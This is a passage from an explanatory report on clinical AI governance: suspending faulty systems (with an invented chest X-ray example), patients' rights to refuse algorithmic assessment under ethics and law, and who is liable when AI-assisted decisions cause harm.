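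The written comments are more useful. Some staff regretted losing the tool's clinical value or the faster pathway, while others were relieved. Staff also wrote about the emotional work of dealing with patients whose cases the AI had escalated. Only five of the 40 were reporting staff, the people who interpret the images. Two of them were disappointed, and one admitted having come to rely on the tool. Although this was only one person, a hospital would want to know about such reliance before switching a tool off.

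Packer and colleagues propose withdrawing a system in three phases: an assessment beforehand, a gradual transition, and support for staff afterwards. This suits a trust whose funding or contract is ending. But a hospital that discovers its software is missing cancers can't phase it out over several months. It would need to have done the assessment before launch, by working out who depends on the tool and what they would do without it.

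Some staff may have lost the skill to do the work without AI, as the endoscopists who used it routinely began to, and newer staff may never have learned it. Cancer clinicians in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* suggested doing a set amount of work without AI and having younger doctors redo some of what the software has done. This uses up some of the time the software saves, but it keeps staff able to do the work if the system is switched off.

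When a system is switched off, even skilled staff need enough time to do its work by hand. Before treating cancer with radiation, specialists outline the nearby organs on a scan so that the beam can avoid them. A clinical scientist quoted in *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* said this takes half an hour to two hours per patient by hand, compared with five or ten minutes for the software. Without the tool, a department with ten new patients a day would need 5 to 20 hours of specialist time daily for this task. If it had already cut specialist posts or used the time saved to treat more patients, treatment would be delayed.

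Contracts can also make managers reluctant to switch a system off, because the hospital may have to keep paying for it and a replacement can take a long time to buy. When NHS networks bought AI for chest imaging, contracts expected by November 2023 were signed between March and September 2024 in the cases studied closely, according to *Early NHS rollout of chest AI reveals complex slow progress*. A hospital can protect itself by negotiating, ideally before signing, a right to suspend the system without penalty and to keep its records afterwards.

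Patients can depend on a system too. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* warns that suddenly ending an AI mental health service could cause distress, panic or relapse. It recommends reducing use gradually, letting people take a summary of their data with them, and referring them to other help.

Switching off a faulty system makes the problem look solved, so the people it has already assessed are easy to forget. A care agency that kept their old answers can run them through a corrected formula, though it should also ask whether each person's needs have changed. A hospital can re-read old scans. Both need to know which version of the software decided each case.

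### From first alarm to past decisions

This example uses an invented English trust with two hospitals, East and West, and invented software that analyses every chest X-ray. The software files the X-rays it classifies as normal, without review by a radiologist, and sends the rest to be read. Each hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, and the software usually files 30% of them.

Before launch, the trust agreed on two rules. If the software files more than 36% of X-rays at either hospital in a week, two radiologists re-read 100 of the filed X-rays within a day. If they find three or more that needed follow-up, the radiologist on duty must suspend automatic filing. In testing, the software missed something in 0.5% of the X-rays it filed. At that rate, only about one re-read in 70 would find three or more misses, so the rule would seldom suspend software that was performing as well as it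 did in testing.

On a Monday, the dashboard shows that the software filed 41% of East's X-rays last week. The radiologists re-read 100 of them on Tuesday and find five that needed follow-up. The duty radiologist doesn't yet know the cause, so she turns off automatic filing at both hospitals that afternoon. The trust has given her written authority to do this without a meeting.

All X-rays now go to a radiologist. The software used to file about 600 a week across the two hospitals, and at two minutes each that is 20 extra hours of reading a week. The trust had reserved eight hours of its own staff's time, and an outside reading service covers the other twelve. The five patients get phone calls and appointments the same day.

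The clinical safety officer logs the incident and reports it to the developer, the commissioner and the national system. She also saves the images, the software's results and the version number. The developer offers to adjust a setting remotely, but she refuses for now. Shojaei and colleagues advise against local fixes during an investigation, and changing the software before anyone understands the fault could destroy the evidence.

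By Thursday the trust has a likely cause. East installed a new X-ray machine four weeks ago and has used it for more patients each week. Its images have softer contrast, which the software seems to mistake for healthy lung. West has no such machine, and re-reading 200 filed X-rays there turns up one miss, about as many as expected from testing. The AI committee lets West resume on Friday. Shojaei and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hospital stops automatic clearance only for the scanner settings that cause the problem.

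The trust then considers the people it has already told were fine. In the three weeks before the alarm, East's software filed 32%, 34% and 35% of X-rays as normal, each just under the threshold. With the last week's 41%, that makes 1,420 X-rays. If 5% of them show an abnormality the software missed, 71 people are affected, but the 5% comes from a sample of only 100, so the true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 160.

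So the trust re-reads all of these X-rays, which takes about 47 hours. It starts with smokers, people over 50 and anyone who had a cough or weight loss, because a delay could hurt them most. Everyone whose result changes gets a call from a clinician, who explains what happened and books the next test. The trust also writes to their GPs, in case a GP has been treating a cough on the assumption that the X-ray was normal.

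East gets automatic filing back only after the developer has corrected the software and tested it on pictures from the new machine. A radiologist also looks at each of the first 500 X-rays the software files. The committee also replaces the 36% threshold with a monthly re-read of a random sample at each hospital, and requires a test before any new machine goes into use.

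## Can a person opt out of being assessed by an algorithm?

Suspending a faulty system protects every patient at once, but only the hospital, the developer or an outside authority can do it. A patient who would rather not have software assess her, even if it works well, needs an opt-out. An opt-out is the only one of the five powers over a decision that lets her stop the assessment before it starts.

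### Refusing data use, refusing AI and refusing a decision without a human

People who say they want to opt out of AI can mean quite different things.

| What the person refuses | How she might put it | What changes if she succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The use of her data to build systems | "Don't train software on my records" | Developers don't get her records, and her own care stays the same |
| An algorithm's part in her care | "Don't let software look at my mole" | A person does the work without the software |
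| A decision without a human | "Don't let software decide alone" | The software can still advise, but a person has to decide |

The NHS in England has offered a national data opt-out since 2018, and more than three million patients have used it. It stops care organisations from using a patient's confidential records for research and planning, but it doesn't apply to the patient's own care. Even if Joan Ellery, the invented patient with the mole, had opted out, the hospital could still run her photograph through DERM.

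The data opt-out doesn't even stop every use of Ellery's data. It doesn't cover anonymised data, so a developer may still be able to train a model on her records once the NHS has removed everything that identifies her. If she refuses DERM at the clinic, her other records stay available for research unless she also registers for the opt-out.

Article 22 of the GDPR and its British replacement give some support to people who object to a decision made without human involvement, but they don't help a patient who wants no software used at all.

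### What patients and professionals want

Surveys suggest both objections are common. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 American adults.

| Task | Open to AI doing it alone | Open to it if a human does a final review | Not open to AI doing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering prescription refills | 17% | 53% | 21% |
| Analysing medical scans | 6% | 60% | 26% |
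| Making a diagnosis | 3% | 47% | 41% |
| Deciding an insurance claim | 5% | 38% | 46% |

A rule requiring a human decision would satisfy the 47% who accept AI diagnosis with a final review, but not the 41% who don't want AI making diagnoses at all.

*Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a larger survey of 5,330 American adults by West Health and Gallup. In it, 56% were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override them, and only 9% wanted AI to decide without a doctor's review. About as many people were comfortable with AI reviewing their scans subject to a doctor's override (53%) as with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI (52%). So people may care less about who looks first than about whether a doctor can change the result. Doctors underestimate this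 tolerance, as only 36% of doctors in a separate survey of 1,007 clinicians thought most of their patients would be comfortable with such an arrangement.

Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), which draws on the same June survey, reports that 53% feel they have little or no say over whether a provider uses AI in their care. Some 63% want more say, while 21% are comfortable with what they have. Only 16% said a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. People can't opt out of AI use they don't know about, and 72% said it was extremely or very important for providers to tell them.

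Professionals are less convinced that patients need to know. In Welsh focus groups described in *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales*, health professionals thought that a clinician who makes the decision herself doesn't need consent to use AI in reaching it. This matches current practice, since Michelle Mello and colleagues point out in Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) that doctors don't usually mention the software that reads a heart trace. But they add that American law on informed consent requires doctors to disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient's decision, and many patients say AI would. Mello and her colleagues still don't want doctors to disclose every tool, because that could overwhelm patients and erode their trust, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating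 AI in Health Care*.

There is little British evidence on refusal itself. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, surveyed 42 people, mostly patients and health professionals. Twenty-seven rated it essential or important that patients with capacity can reject AI in their care, and two thought it unimportant. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but one respondent raised a practical question: "If they say no, then what? No treatment?"

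Some patients wanted to be able to refuse AI before most of today's software existed. *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on focus groups held with 87 American patients just before the pandemic. They wanted to be able to opt out, even though none of them knew of AI having affected their care.

People's choices in a clinic can differ greatly from what they tell a pollster. In the skin-cancer study by Lucy Thomas and colleagues, 86% of patients agreed to let the software decide, while 3% of Pew's respondents were open to AI diagnosing on its own. The two groups answered different questions in different health systems. The patients were also worried about a particular lesion, and agreeing may have seemed like the quickest way to get an answer.

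### The argument for a right to refuse

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have made the best-known case for letting patients refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning. Their argument can be set out like this:

1. Patients are entitled to make choices about their care that fit their own values.
2. Doctors help them to work out what those values are and to act on them, partly through the way they diagnose and plan treatment.
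3. AI systems can be biased, and they are often too opaque for anyone to tell whether bias has affected a particular patient.
4. People can have rational concerns about what AI will do to health care and to society, and they should be able to act on those concerns.
5. To keep the doctor's help, avoid the bias or act on the concerns, a patient must be able to decline AI.
6. So patients should have a right to have doctors alone diagnose them and plan their treatment.

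The right doesn't exclude all equipment containing AI, as Ploug and Holm (2023) explain in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*. A patient could accept a scanner that uses AI to sharpen its pictures and still insist that a doctor make the diagnosis.

The point about values is strongest when software replaces the conversation with a doctor. If Ellery's dermatologist reads DERM's label and then discusses the mole with her for twenty minutes, Ellery has lost little of what premise 2 protects.

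One objection to premise 3 is that doctors are biased too, and nobody can see inside their heads either. Ploug and Holm answer that a doctor can at least give reasons and reconsider. A fixed model makes the same mistake every time it gets the same data, so running it again does not help. The argument is also stronger for some patients than others. A black patient who refuses DERM because developers have tested it on so few people with black skin is judging the evidence sensibly.

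Premise 4 is the most unusual, because it would hold even if the software were perfect. Ploug and Holm think the right to a doctor's diagnosis is best justified as a way to protect citizens as political actors. For example, someone who fears that health care will come to depend on a few technology companies could refuse to add to the demand for their products. But the concern has to meet standards of rationality and public reason, so somebody would have to judge it. A receptionist can't be expected to decide whether a patient's objection is a reasonable political view, a religious belief or a dislike of computers. It would be simpler and fairer to base the right on the patient's autonomy and not ask for her reasons. This would probably widen the right and so make the practical objections harder to answer.

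### Why Ploug and Holm prefer a second opinion

By 2023 Ploug and Holm had come to think that refusing assessment by an algorithm protects patients rather poorly. They argued that a patient who refuses can avoid the consequences of a bad diagnosis but can't correct it, and gives up whatever benefits the software offers. They also expected that, as those benefits grow, more people will agree without thinking, as they already do with other consent forms.

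They therefore argue for a right to a second opinion on AI diagnoses. People have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm, and AI will inevitably harm some patients, because no system is perfectly accurate or free of bias. A second opinion lets the patient challenge an error without giving up the technology. The health system would have to provide it, and it could come from another AI system if that system was substantially independent of the first.

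It is hard to make two systems' errors independent. Suppose one system misses 50 of every 1,000 cancers. If a second system also missed 5% and its errors were unrelated to the first's, both would miss the same cancer in only two or three cases. But if the second system missed half of those 50 because both were trained on similar images, both would wrongly clear 25 patients.

Patients also have to ask for a second opinion. People usually do so when a diagnosis worries them, so someone whose mole the software has wrongly labelled benign has less reason to ask. A second opinion also doesn't address a patient's political objection to AI, particularly if that opinion comes from AI too.

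A right to refuse is compatible with a right to a second opinion, and Ploug seems to want both. In the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, he and his co-authors call for both a right to give or withdraw consent and a right to a second opinion. He and Holm also want patients to have a right to be offered an AI diagnosis if it is likely to be better than a doctor's, even if no doctor can explain it.

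### Objections to a right to refuse

One objection to an opt-out is that patients don't usually choose how a laboratory analyses their samples. Redrup Hill and colleagues heard it in workshops with 31 developers, clinicians, patient representatives and other experts. Pathologists and developers asked why AI should be treated differently from other sophisticated technology, and one participant said that the NHS "is not designed for choice". Others worried about patients who don't trust AI but will have no alternative.

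The comparison with a laboratory works well for software that counts cells for a pathologist to interpret, but less well for software that discharges people. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* (Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing AI with a trainee surgeon instead. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who takes a meaningful part in their operation, even though they don't choose the surgeon's instruments. On that view, the question is how much the software contributes to the decision.

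A more serious objection is that opting out takes up dermatologists' time, though how much depends on how many people refuse. If 14% of patients declined autonomous skin assessment, as in Thomas's study, that would be 140 in every 1,000. If the software would have discharged 30% of those 140, dermatologists would have to see 42 extra people, because the other 98 would have gone to a dermatologist anyway. If 41% refused, the share of Pew's respondents who aren't open to AI making a diagnosis, there would be 123 extra appointments at the same discharge rate. Each extra appointment could delay someone who did accept the software.

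Offering assessment by a person also has a fixed cost, because a hospital needs someone who can still do the work without the software, even in a month when only three people ask. But the hospital would need some of that spending even if nobody opted out, because it must still be able to assess patients when the software has to be switched off.

Assessment by a person may also be worse. In the experiment with dermatology doctors and CORA, the doctors alone gave more than twice as many wrong answers as the program did. A patient who refused a program like that in a real clinic might be choosing a less accurate diagnosis. One of Smith and Ives's respondents compared such patients with people who refuse vaccines.

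That is a good reason to tell patients the error rates but a poor reason to overrule them, because competent adults can already refuse an operation that would save their lives. The case is different when someone refuses on behalf of a child, or asks a doctor to do something the doctor thinks is unsafe. Human review also isn't always worse. NICE's assessors estimated that adding a professional's second read to DERM would catch more cancers than DERM alone, but would lead to many more appointments.

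Some algorithms can't be separated from the service. Bioethics Today's *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine* notes that a patient can decline to talk to a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, but neither she nor her doctor can typically opt out of a sepsis warning built into the hospital's records system. A hospital could in theory hide one patient's alerts, but a nurse who knew that the system might have detected a deadly infection would be in an impossible position.

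Queues create a similar problem. If software ranks 500 people by need and one of them refuses to be scored, somebody still has to place her on the list. Putting her last would punish her for refusing, and putting her first would encourage others to refuse. A manager could read her file and guess where she belongs, but he would be comparing her with 499 people ranked by software.

The objections narrow the right to opt out but don't defeat it in general. The right is most defensible when the software's result largely settles what happens to one patient and a competent person could do the same job in reasonable time. The DERM pathway fits that description, unlike a sepsis alert. If a patient can't opt out, the hospital has more reason to prove that the software is safe.

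### A qualified right to refuse language models

Language models make the boundaries of an opt-out harder to draw, because a clinic may use the same kind of software to write notes, search records and suggest diagnoses. Temsah and colleagues argue on ethical grounds for a qualified right to refuse. They present no new data, and one of the four authors is the chief editor of the journal that published the paper.

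They distinguish negative claims from positive ones. A patient makes a negative claim when she asks staff not to do something, such as send her records to an outside company. She makes a positive claim when she asks the hospital to provide something, such as a separate service whose staff don't use AI. They think negative claims can carry a lot of weight, especially when they concern privacy, while a hospital may weigh positive claims against safety, fairness and its resources.

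They also set out what a clinician should do when a patient refuses. Suppose Ellery tells her GP, "I don't want a language model involved in my care." He asks what worries her, and she says she doesn't want a company to have a recording of their conversation. He explains that the program he uses to draft his notes sends the audio to a supplier. He can switch it off and type, which will take a few minutes longer. But the hospital he is referring her to uses a language model to summarise letters, and he can't promise that staff will read hers without it. He writes down what they have agreed and what he couldn't offer.

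Letting people refuse a single use of AI would resolve many objections without much expense, because people often dislike one particular use. But if a patient refuses AI note-taking, somebody has to find time to type the notes. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI note-taking, finds that the guidance doesn't fully assign the work a refusal creates. Australian guidance lets clinics tell patients about the software with a poster in the waiting room. A checklist from Saskatchewan requires a procedure for getting express written consent. Unlike a poster, a request for consent gives the patient a moment to say no.

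The distinction between negative and positive claims no longer holds when software does the whole task. If Ellery says "don't let DERM look at my mole", she has made a negative claim, and the hospital could respect it by doing nothing. But then nobody would look at the mole. Her refusal is only useful if a dermatologist examines it instead, and asking for that is a positive claim.

Temsah and colleagues write that refusal should not lead to the "denial or reduction of otherwise appropriate care". They also say that a hospital need not maintain a full parallel service, and that clinicians should explain if no equivalent exists. But a hospital with no equivalent can't always avoid reducing care for patients who refuse. Much of their position depends on what is "feasible", which the hospital decides. A hospital that had made its last human readers redundant could truthfully tell patients that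 a human reading wasn't available. Yu takes a firmer position, arguing that a right to refuse is meaningful only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists.

### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California has gone further than most places in writing an opt-out into law. The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use the technology for significant decisions, which include providing or denying healthcare services, have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules for those decisions. They must tell people about the technology before using it on them and generally let them opt out. If the software is already processing someone's data when they opt out, the business has up to 15 working days to stop.

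The exceptions remove much of this right to opt out. The regulations cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply to a business if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. So the regulations let people refuse a decision made without a human, but not a doctor's use of AI advice.

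Even when software decides alone, the business doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must consider what the person submits and have the authority to overturn the decision. Many businesses will probably choose to offer appeals, because only people who are unhappy with the result will use them. The person affected then can't refuse an automated decision in advance, but can have it reviewed afterwards.

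The largest gap is health data, because California's privacy act exempts medical information that the federal health privacy law (HIPAA) or the state's own medical confidentiality law already protects. The act also applies mainly to larger for-profit businesses, so it doesn't cover public agencies or most non-profit hospitals. The regulator's list of significant decisions leaves out insurance too, although Pew found that insurance claims drew the most opposition to AI. The opt-out therefore applies mostly to companies that make decisions about health services using data that neither medical privacy law covers, such as shopping or location records. These rules probably won't let a Californian opt out of having her hospital use software to read her scan.

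Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given people notice, a chance to correct wrong data and, where technically feasible, an appeal to a human against an adverse decision, but no general right to opt out. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps versions of the notice, correction and human review provisions but drops many of the original duties on companies to prevent discrimination.

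An older law, the Colorado Privacy Act, which took effect in 2023, does let people in Colorado refuse profiling that leads to significant decisions, including decisions about health care. But a company can turn down the request if a human was meaningfully involved, and the Act exempts health information that HIPAA protects. In both states, then, patients' right to refuse is weakest in the places where they are most likely to receive care.

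### Hello Baby lets parents decline a score

Allegheny County, whose Family Screening Tool scores families after someone reports them, has also run a voluntary programme for parents of newborns, called Hello Baby, since 2020. A model uses county records to estimate which families are most likely to have serious difficulties, and the county offers those families the most intensive support, such as regular help from a caseworker. Other families get lighter help, including a website and a phone line.

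Parents receive information about the programme around the time of the birth and can opt out of the scoring. The county has said that it won't use the scores in child-protection investigations. Opting out has little downside for either side, because the family can still ask for help and the county loses only one way of finding out who might want it.

The county still scores everyone who does not opt out. A mother recovering from a birth may not read a leaflet about predictive modelling. If 1% of parents opted out, the other 99% might be content with the score or might not know that it exists. To find out, the county would need to ask a sample of parents whether they remembered being told. It could also ask for consent first, but it would then probably miss some of the families it most wants to reach.

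Parents cannot opt out of the Family Screening Tool. The county couldn't easily let them, because a parent who was harming a child would have a reason to opt out.

### Refusing when you need help now

Hello Baby's opt-out works because parents can refuse the score and lose very little. Someone who urgently needs a service rarely has that freedom. If Ellery's hospital offered her DERM on Thursday or a dermatologist in five weeks, she would be free to refuse DERM only if she could bear to wait five weeks to find out whether she had melanoma. Her agreement would show that she wanted an answer soon, but it would show very little about what she thought of the software.

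One participant in the Welsh focus groups, asked about deciding for someone else, said they would refuse AI that only made things faster but accept it if no human could do the job. In that case "you're kind of forced to", they said, though they wouldn't be happy about it.

A hospital can reduce this pressure by giving people who refuse the same deadline as everyone else. The NHS in England already aims to tell people with an urgent cancer referral within 28 days whether they have cancer, and that target applies whether software or a dermatologist assesses them first. If people who refused the software regularly waited longer than those who accepted it, the hospital would know that opting out put patients at a disadvantage. It could publish both waiting times and show them to patients before they choose.

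An older Australian who refuses to be classified by the Integrated Assessment Tool can't get funded home care, because she has no other way to get a funding level. Traditional Medicare patients in the six WISeR states can't opt out of the contractor's review either, because the contractor reviews the treatment afterwards if it hasn't done so beforehand.

For people in that position, a quick review by someone who can change the result is more useful than a right to refuse. A man who can't get out of bed without help needs somebody to come tomorrow morning. He would be better off accepting the algorithm's eight hours of care today and having a person review that number within the week than refusing the score and waiting two months for an assessor to start from scratch. This only works if the help starts straight away and continues during the review.

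## Who is answerable when a decision made with an algorithm does harm?

A quick review can correct a wrong care level, but some harms, such as a heart attack, can't be undone. When an algorithm has contributed to serious harm, the family may want compensation, the regulator may ask whether the doctor is fit to practise, and the public may want to know why the hospital bought the software.

### Liability, discipline and public accountability

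Legal liability means having to pay compensation or obey a court order. Professional discipline can mean losing a job or licence. Public accountability means having to explain a decision to people who can change the policy or remove whoever made it.

The Australian government eventually repaid the debts from Robodebt, its unlawful debt scheme, and settled a class action. In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had breached their code of conduct, though he couldn't penalise those who had left. Former ministers had to answer questions in public before a royal commission.

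| Who | Legal liability | Professional discipline | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, nurse or social worker | Yes, for negligence, though the employer usually pays | Yes, by the employer and the professional regulator | Little, apart from giving evidence to an inquest or inquiry |
| Deployer, such as a hospital or council | Yes, for its own failings and its employees' negligence | No, but an inspectorate may restrict its services | Yes, through its board, an ombudsman or elected councillors |
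| Developer | Sometimes, for negligence, a defective product or breach of contract | Rarely, because most software engineers don't need a licence | Little, unless a regulator or parliament investigates |
| Minister | Rarely in person, because the government pays | No | Yes, to parliament and voters |

A clinician can lose the right to practise over one patient, but the people who built or bought the software usually don't face that penalty because they don't need a licence to do their jobs.

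### Liability sinks and moral crumple zones

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for an automated system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, lost control. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes rather than how automation had left them unprepared.

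Lawton, Porter and Habli (2025) make a similar argument about law in *Avoiding the AI ‘Off-Switch’*. They warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks", absorbing the liability for harm that developers and managers helped to cause through choices the clinicians did not control.

Their white paper, from a project at the University of York, draws on an experiment with NHS clinicians in diabetes care and obstetrics. Each clinician held three mock consultations with actors, working in a different one of six ways each time. Five of these used a mock-up of an AI tool and one used no AI. Clinicians generally preferred the version that gave them facts, such as the risk of a complication, without recommending a treatment. Several were badly shaken when they disagreed with the tool. When asked who would be liable if something went wrong, clinicians said that they would be, and one replied, "I am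 wholly liable."

Lawton and colleagues say the clinicians were right about this, but their view needs qualifying for NHS hospitals. When a patient brings a claim under England's main NHS negligence scheme, the NHS body is the defendant and NHS Resolution, which runs the scheme, meets the costs, according to University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's *Who are NHS Resolution?*. An employed hospital doctor therefore seldom pays. She can still face her regulator, an inquest and years of worry, so "liability sink" describes the blame she may take more accurately than her financial risk. The MPS Foundation, which is linked to an organisation that defends doctors against claims, funded the research.

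### Two patients sent home

Dr Amin, a fictional emergency doctor in England, uses software that reads heart traces and blood tests and recommends whether to admit people with chest pain.

Suppose a doctor uses software that advises whether to admit patients. It recommends sending her first patient home. She agrees, and he has a heart attack that night. It recommends admitting the second, but she thinks he has strained a muscle and sends him home, and he has a heart attack too. She sent both patients home, but she followed wrong advice in the first case and overrode correct advice in the second.

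A court would decide whether a doctor was negligent by applying the Bolam test, which asks whether a responsible body of doctors would have done the same. A later case, Bolitho, added that those doctors' opinion must stand up to logical analysis. NHS Resolution expects both cases to keep governing claims that involve AI, but no judgment has yet clarified how they will apply.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led legal group, published a statement on liability for AI. The statement is not binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton points out. It concludes that English law can mostly deal with harm from AI without special legislation, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

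The first patient's case is difficult for that conclusion. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that a doctor who doesn't understand a tool, or doesn't supervise its output, risks being found negligent. But if Amin understood the software and reasonably relied on it, she was not negligent and the claim against her fails.

The first patient could sue the NHS trust instead. A trust has a non-delegable duty of care, which means it stays responsible for its patients' care even when someone else provides part of it on its behalf. Clyde & Co think a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the AI tool was defective. However, the duty is to make sure somebody takes reasonable care, not to guarantee a good result. If the trust chose the software carefully, trained its staff and monitored the results, and the developer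 was careful too, the patient may have no negligence claim against anyone.

The second patient has a more obvious argument. Amin's lawyers would have to show that responsible doctors might also have sent him home, and the other side would ask why she ignored a correct warning. The warning doesn't prove she was negligent, because a doctor can reasonably disagree with software that turns out to be right. But it is awkward evidence, and Lawton and colleagues fear that doctors will follow advice they doubt to avoid being asked why they ignored it.

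In an experiment with American adults, accepting AI advice to give standard care reduced a doctor's risk of liability, but rejecting advice to depart from standard care didn't give similar protection. The study has been cited as suggesting that jurors find it more reasonable to accept AI advice than to reject it, even when the advice departs from standard care, but its own conclusion was narrower. In England, judges decide clinical negligence cases without juries, so the finding may not apply there.

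Even if Amin was negligent, the patient must prove that her mistake caused the harm. If admission would have given him only a 40% chance of avoiding the heart attack, he would normally lose, because he has to show that admission would probably have prevented it.

Avoiding AI altogether doesn't remove the risk of liability. The taskforce thinks a radiologist might be negligent for not using an effective cancer-detection system if her reasons for refusing didn't stand up to logical analysis.

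Good notes would help Amin in both cases. NHS Resolution advises staff to record why they followed or overrode a recommendation, and trusts to record which version of the software was in use. If Amin wrote that the second patient's pain came only when she pressed on his ribs, a court could judge her reasoning by what she knew at the time.

### The York remedies, tested on both patients

The white paper recommends keeping clinicians responsible for their decisions but making developers share the liability, an arrangement it calls "Clinician responsibility plus".

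| Recommendation | First patient: she followed wrong advice | Second patient: she overrode right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Give clinicians information, not recommendations | A wrong risk figure could mislead her just as badly | She has rejected no recommendation, but must still explain why she discounted a high risk |
| Reform product liability before allowing recommendations | He may gain a claim against the developer | No help, because the software was right |
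| Have developers train clinicians | She may notice that he differs from the patients in the test data | She may learn how reliable such warnings are |
| Don't treat the software as a senior colleague | She feels freer to question it | Protects reasonable disagreement, but may encourage mistaken overrides |
| Let clinicians decide whether to tell patients about AI | He may not know there is a developer to sue | He may not know there was a warning |
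| Design tools with clinicians, and give them the right amount of information | Might prevent the mistake, but doesn't settle who pays | The same |

Restricting software to providing information is the boldest proposal and probably the weakest. It makes the decision more clearly the doctor's, so a developer could argue that its product only supplied a number. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, made much the same argument about its scores. The restriction might also deprive patients of good advice during the years Parliament takes to change the law.

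Encouraging doctors to disagree with a tool can also introduce errors. In the CORA experiment, dermatology doctors changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Guidance on disagreement would therefore need to include evidence about when the particular tool fails, which the training recommendation asks developers to provide. Training also raises what a court may expect of doctors, so a trust that provides it needs to give them time to use what they have learned.

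Letting clinicians decide whether to mention AI conflicts with the other proposals. Lawton and colleagues worry that hearing that the clinician disagrees with the software could alarm a patient during a consultation. But a harmed patient can't bring a claim against the developer if nobody tells him that software was involved. A hospital could let the doctor choose what to say in the consultation and still require full disclosure after an injury.

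Product liability is the only one of the seven that could make somebody else pay the first patient.

### Product liability in Britain and the EU

Under product liability law, an injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Britain's law is the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which dates from a time when products were mostly physical objects. Clyde & Co think it may cover an X-ray machine with AI built in, but probably not a chatbot. The first patient's rights could therefore depend on whether Amin's software came inside a heart monitor or over the internet. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is planning a consultation on whether to extend the definition of a product. If a doctor consults a general-purpose chatbot, suing its developer for negligence may not work either, because the taskforce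 thinks such developers won't usually be liable for harm they couldn't foresee, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*

The same gap affects a trust that has compensated a patient and wants the developer to bear part of the cost. The Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets the trust claim a share only from someone who was also liable to the patient. If the developer was neither negligent nor liable for a defective product, the trust can recover nothing from it unless their contract says otherwise. NHS Resolution therefore tells NHS organisations to make sure that their contracts clearly allow them to recover costs and that the manufacturer has enough insurance.

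The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules. The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs inside a machine, on a hospital's computers or over the internet. It does not cover free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

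Several provisions would help the first patient if he lived in France:

- He can ask a court to make the developer disclose evidence if he first shows that his claim is plausible.
- The court must presume a defect if the developer fails to disclose that evidence, or if the software breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If the case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, he may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The developer can still try to disprove it.
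- The developer remains responsible for harmful updates, and for missing safety updates, while the software is under its control.
- A doctor's mistake doesn't reduce what the developer owes the patient.

He also has more time to claim. Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market, but the directive allows up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. In Britain the limit is ten years, and NHS Resolution warns that product liability law may not cover delayed harm, which is a particular problem with missed cancers.

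Software is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, so one wrong answer doesn't make it defective. If it misses one heart attack in 200 and doctors miss four in 200, a court may well decide that it is safe enough, and the patient whose heart attack it missed would then get nothing from the developer. A no-fault scheme would do more for that patient. Sweden and Denmark compensate many avoidable treatment injuries without making the patient prove that anyone was careless.

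The directive covers death, physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so if an algorithm wrongly cuts someone's home care, they can't claim under the directive unless they are also injured, for example by falling while waiting for help.

### What Britain's National Commission heard and recommended

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain, set up a National Commission on AI in healthcare in September 2025. According to the minutes of their second meeting, the commissioners agreed that unclear liability was a "significant blocker" to adoption.

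MHRA (2026) summarised the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence. Three quarters of the patients and members of the public who answered thought existing liability law was unfit for AI, compared with about half of health professionals and care providers. Most industry respondents (62%) thought the law worked in most cases but had gaps, and 14% thought it was sufficient. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages don't represent the whole population. Industry may be more content with the law because patients rarely sue developers. NHS Resolution says claims are far more likely against the NHS organisation that treated the patient than against the developer.

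The commission also asked who should be liable after harm, and suggested that respondents consider two situations like those of Amin's patients. Some chose the professional, some the provider and others the manufacturer, but they broadly agreed that no single person or institution should carry all the responsibility.

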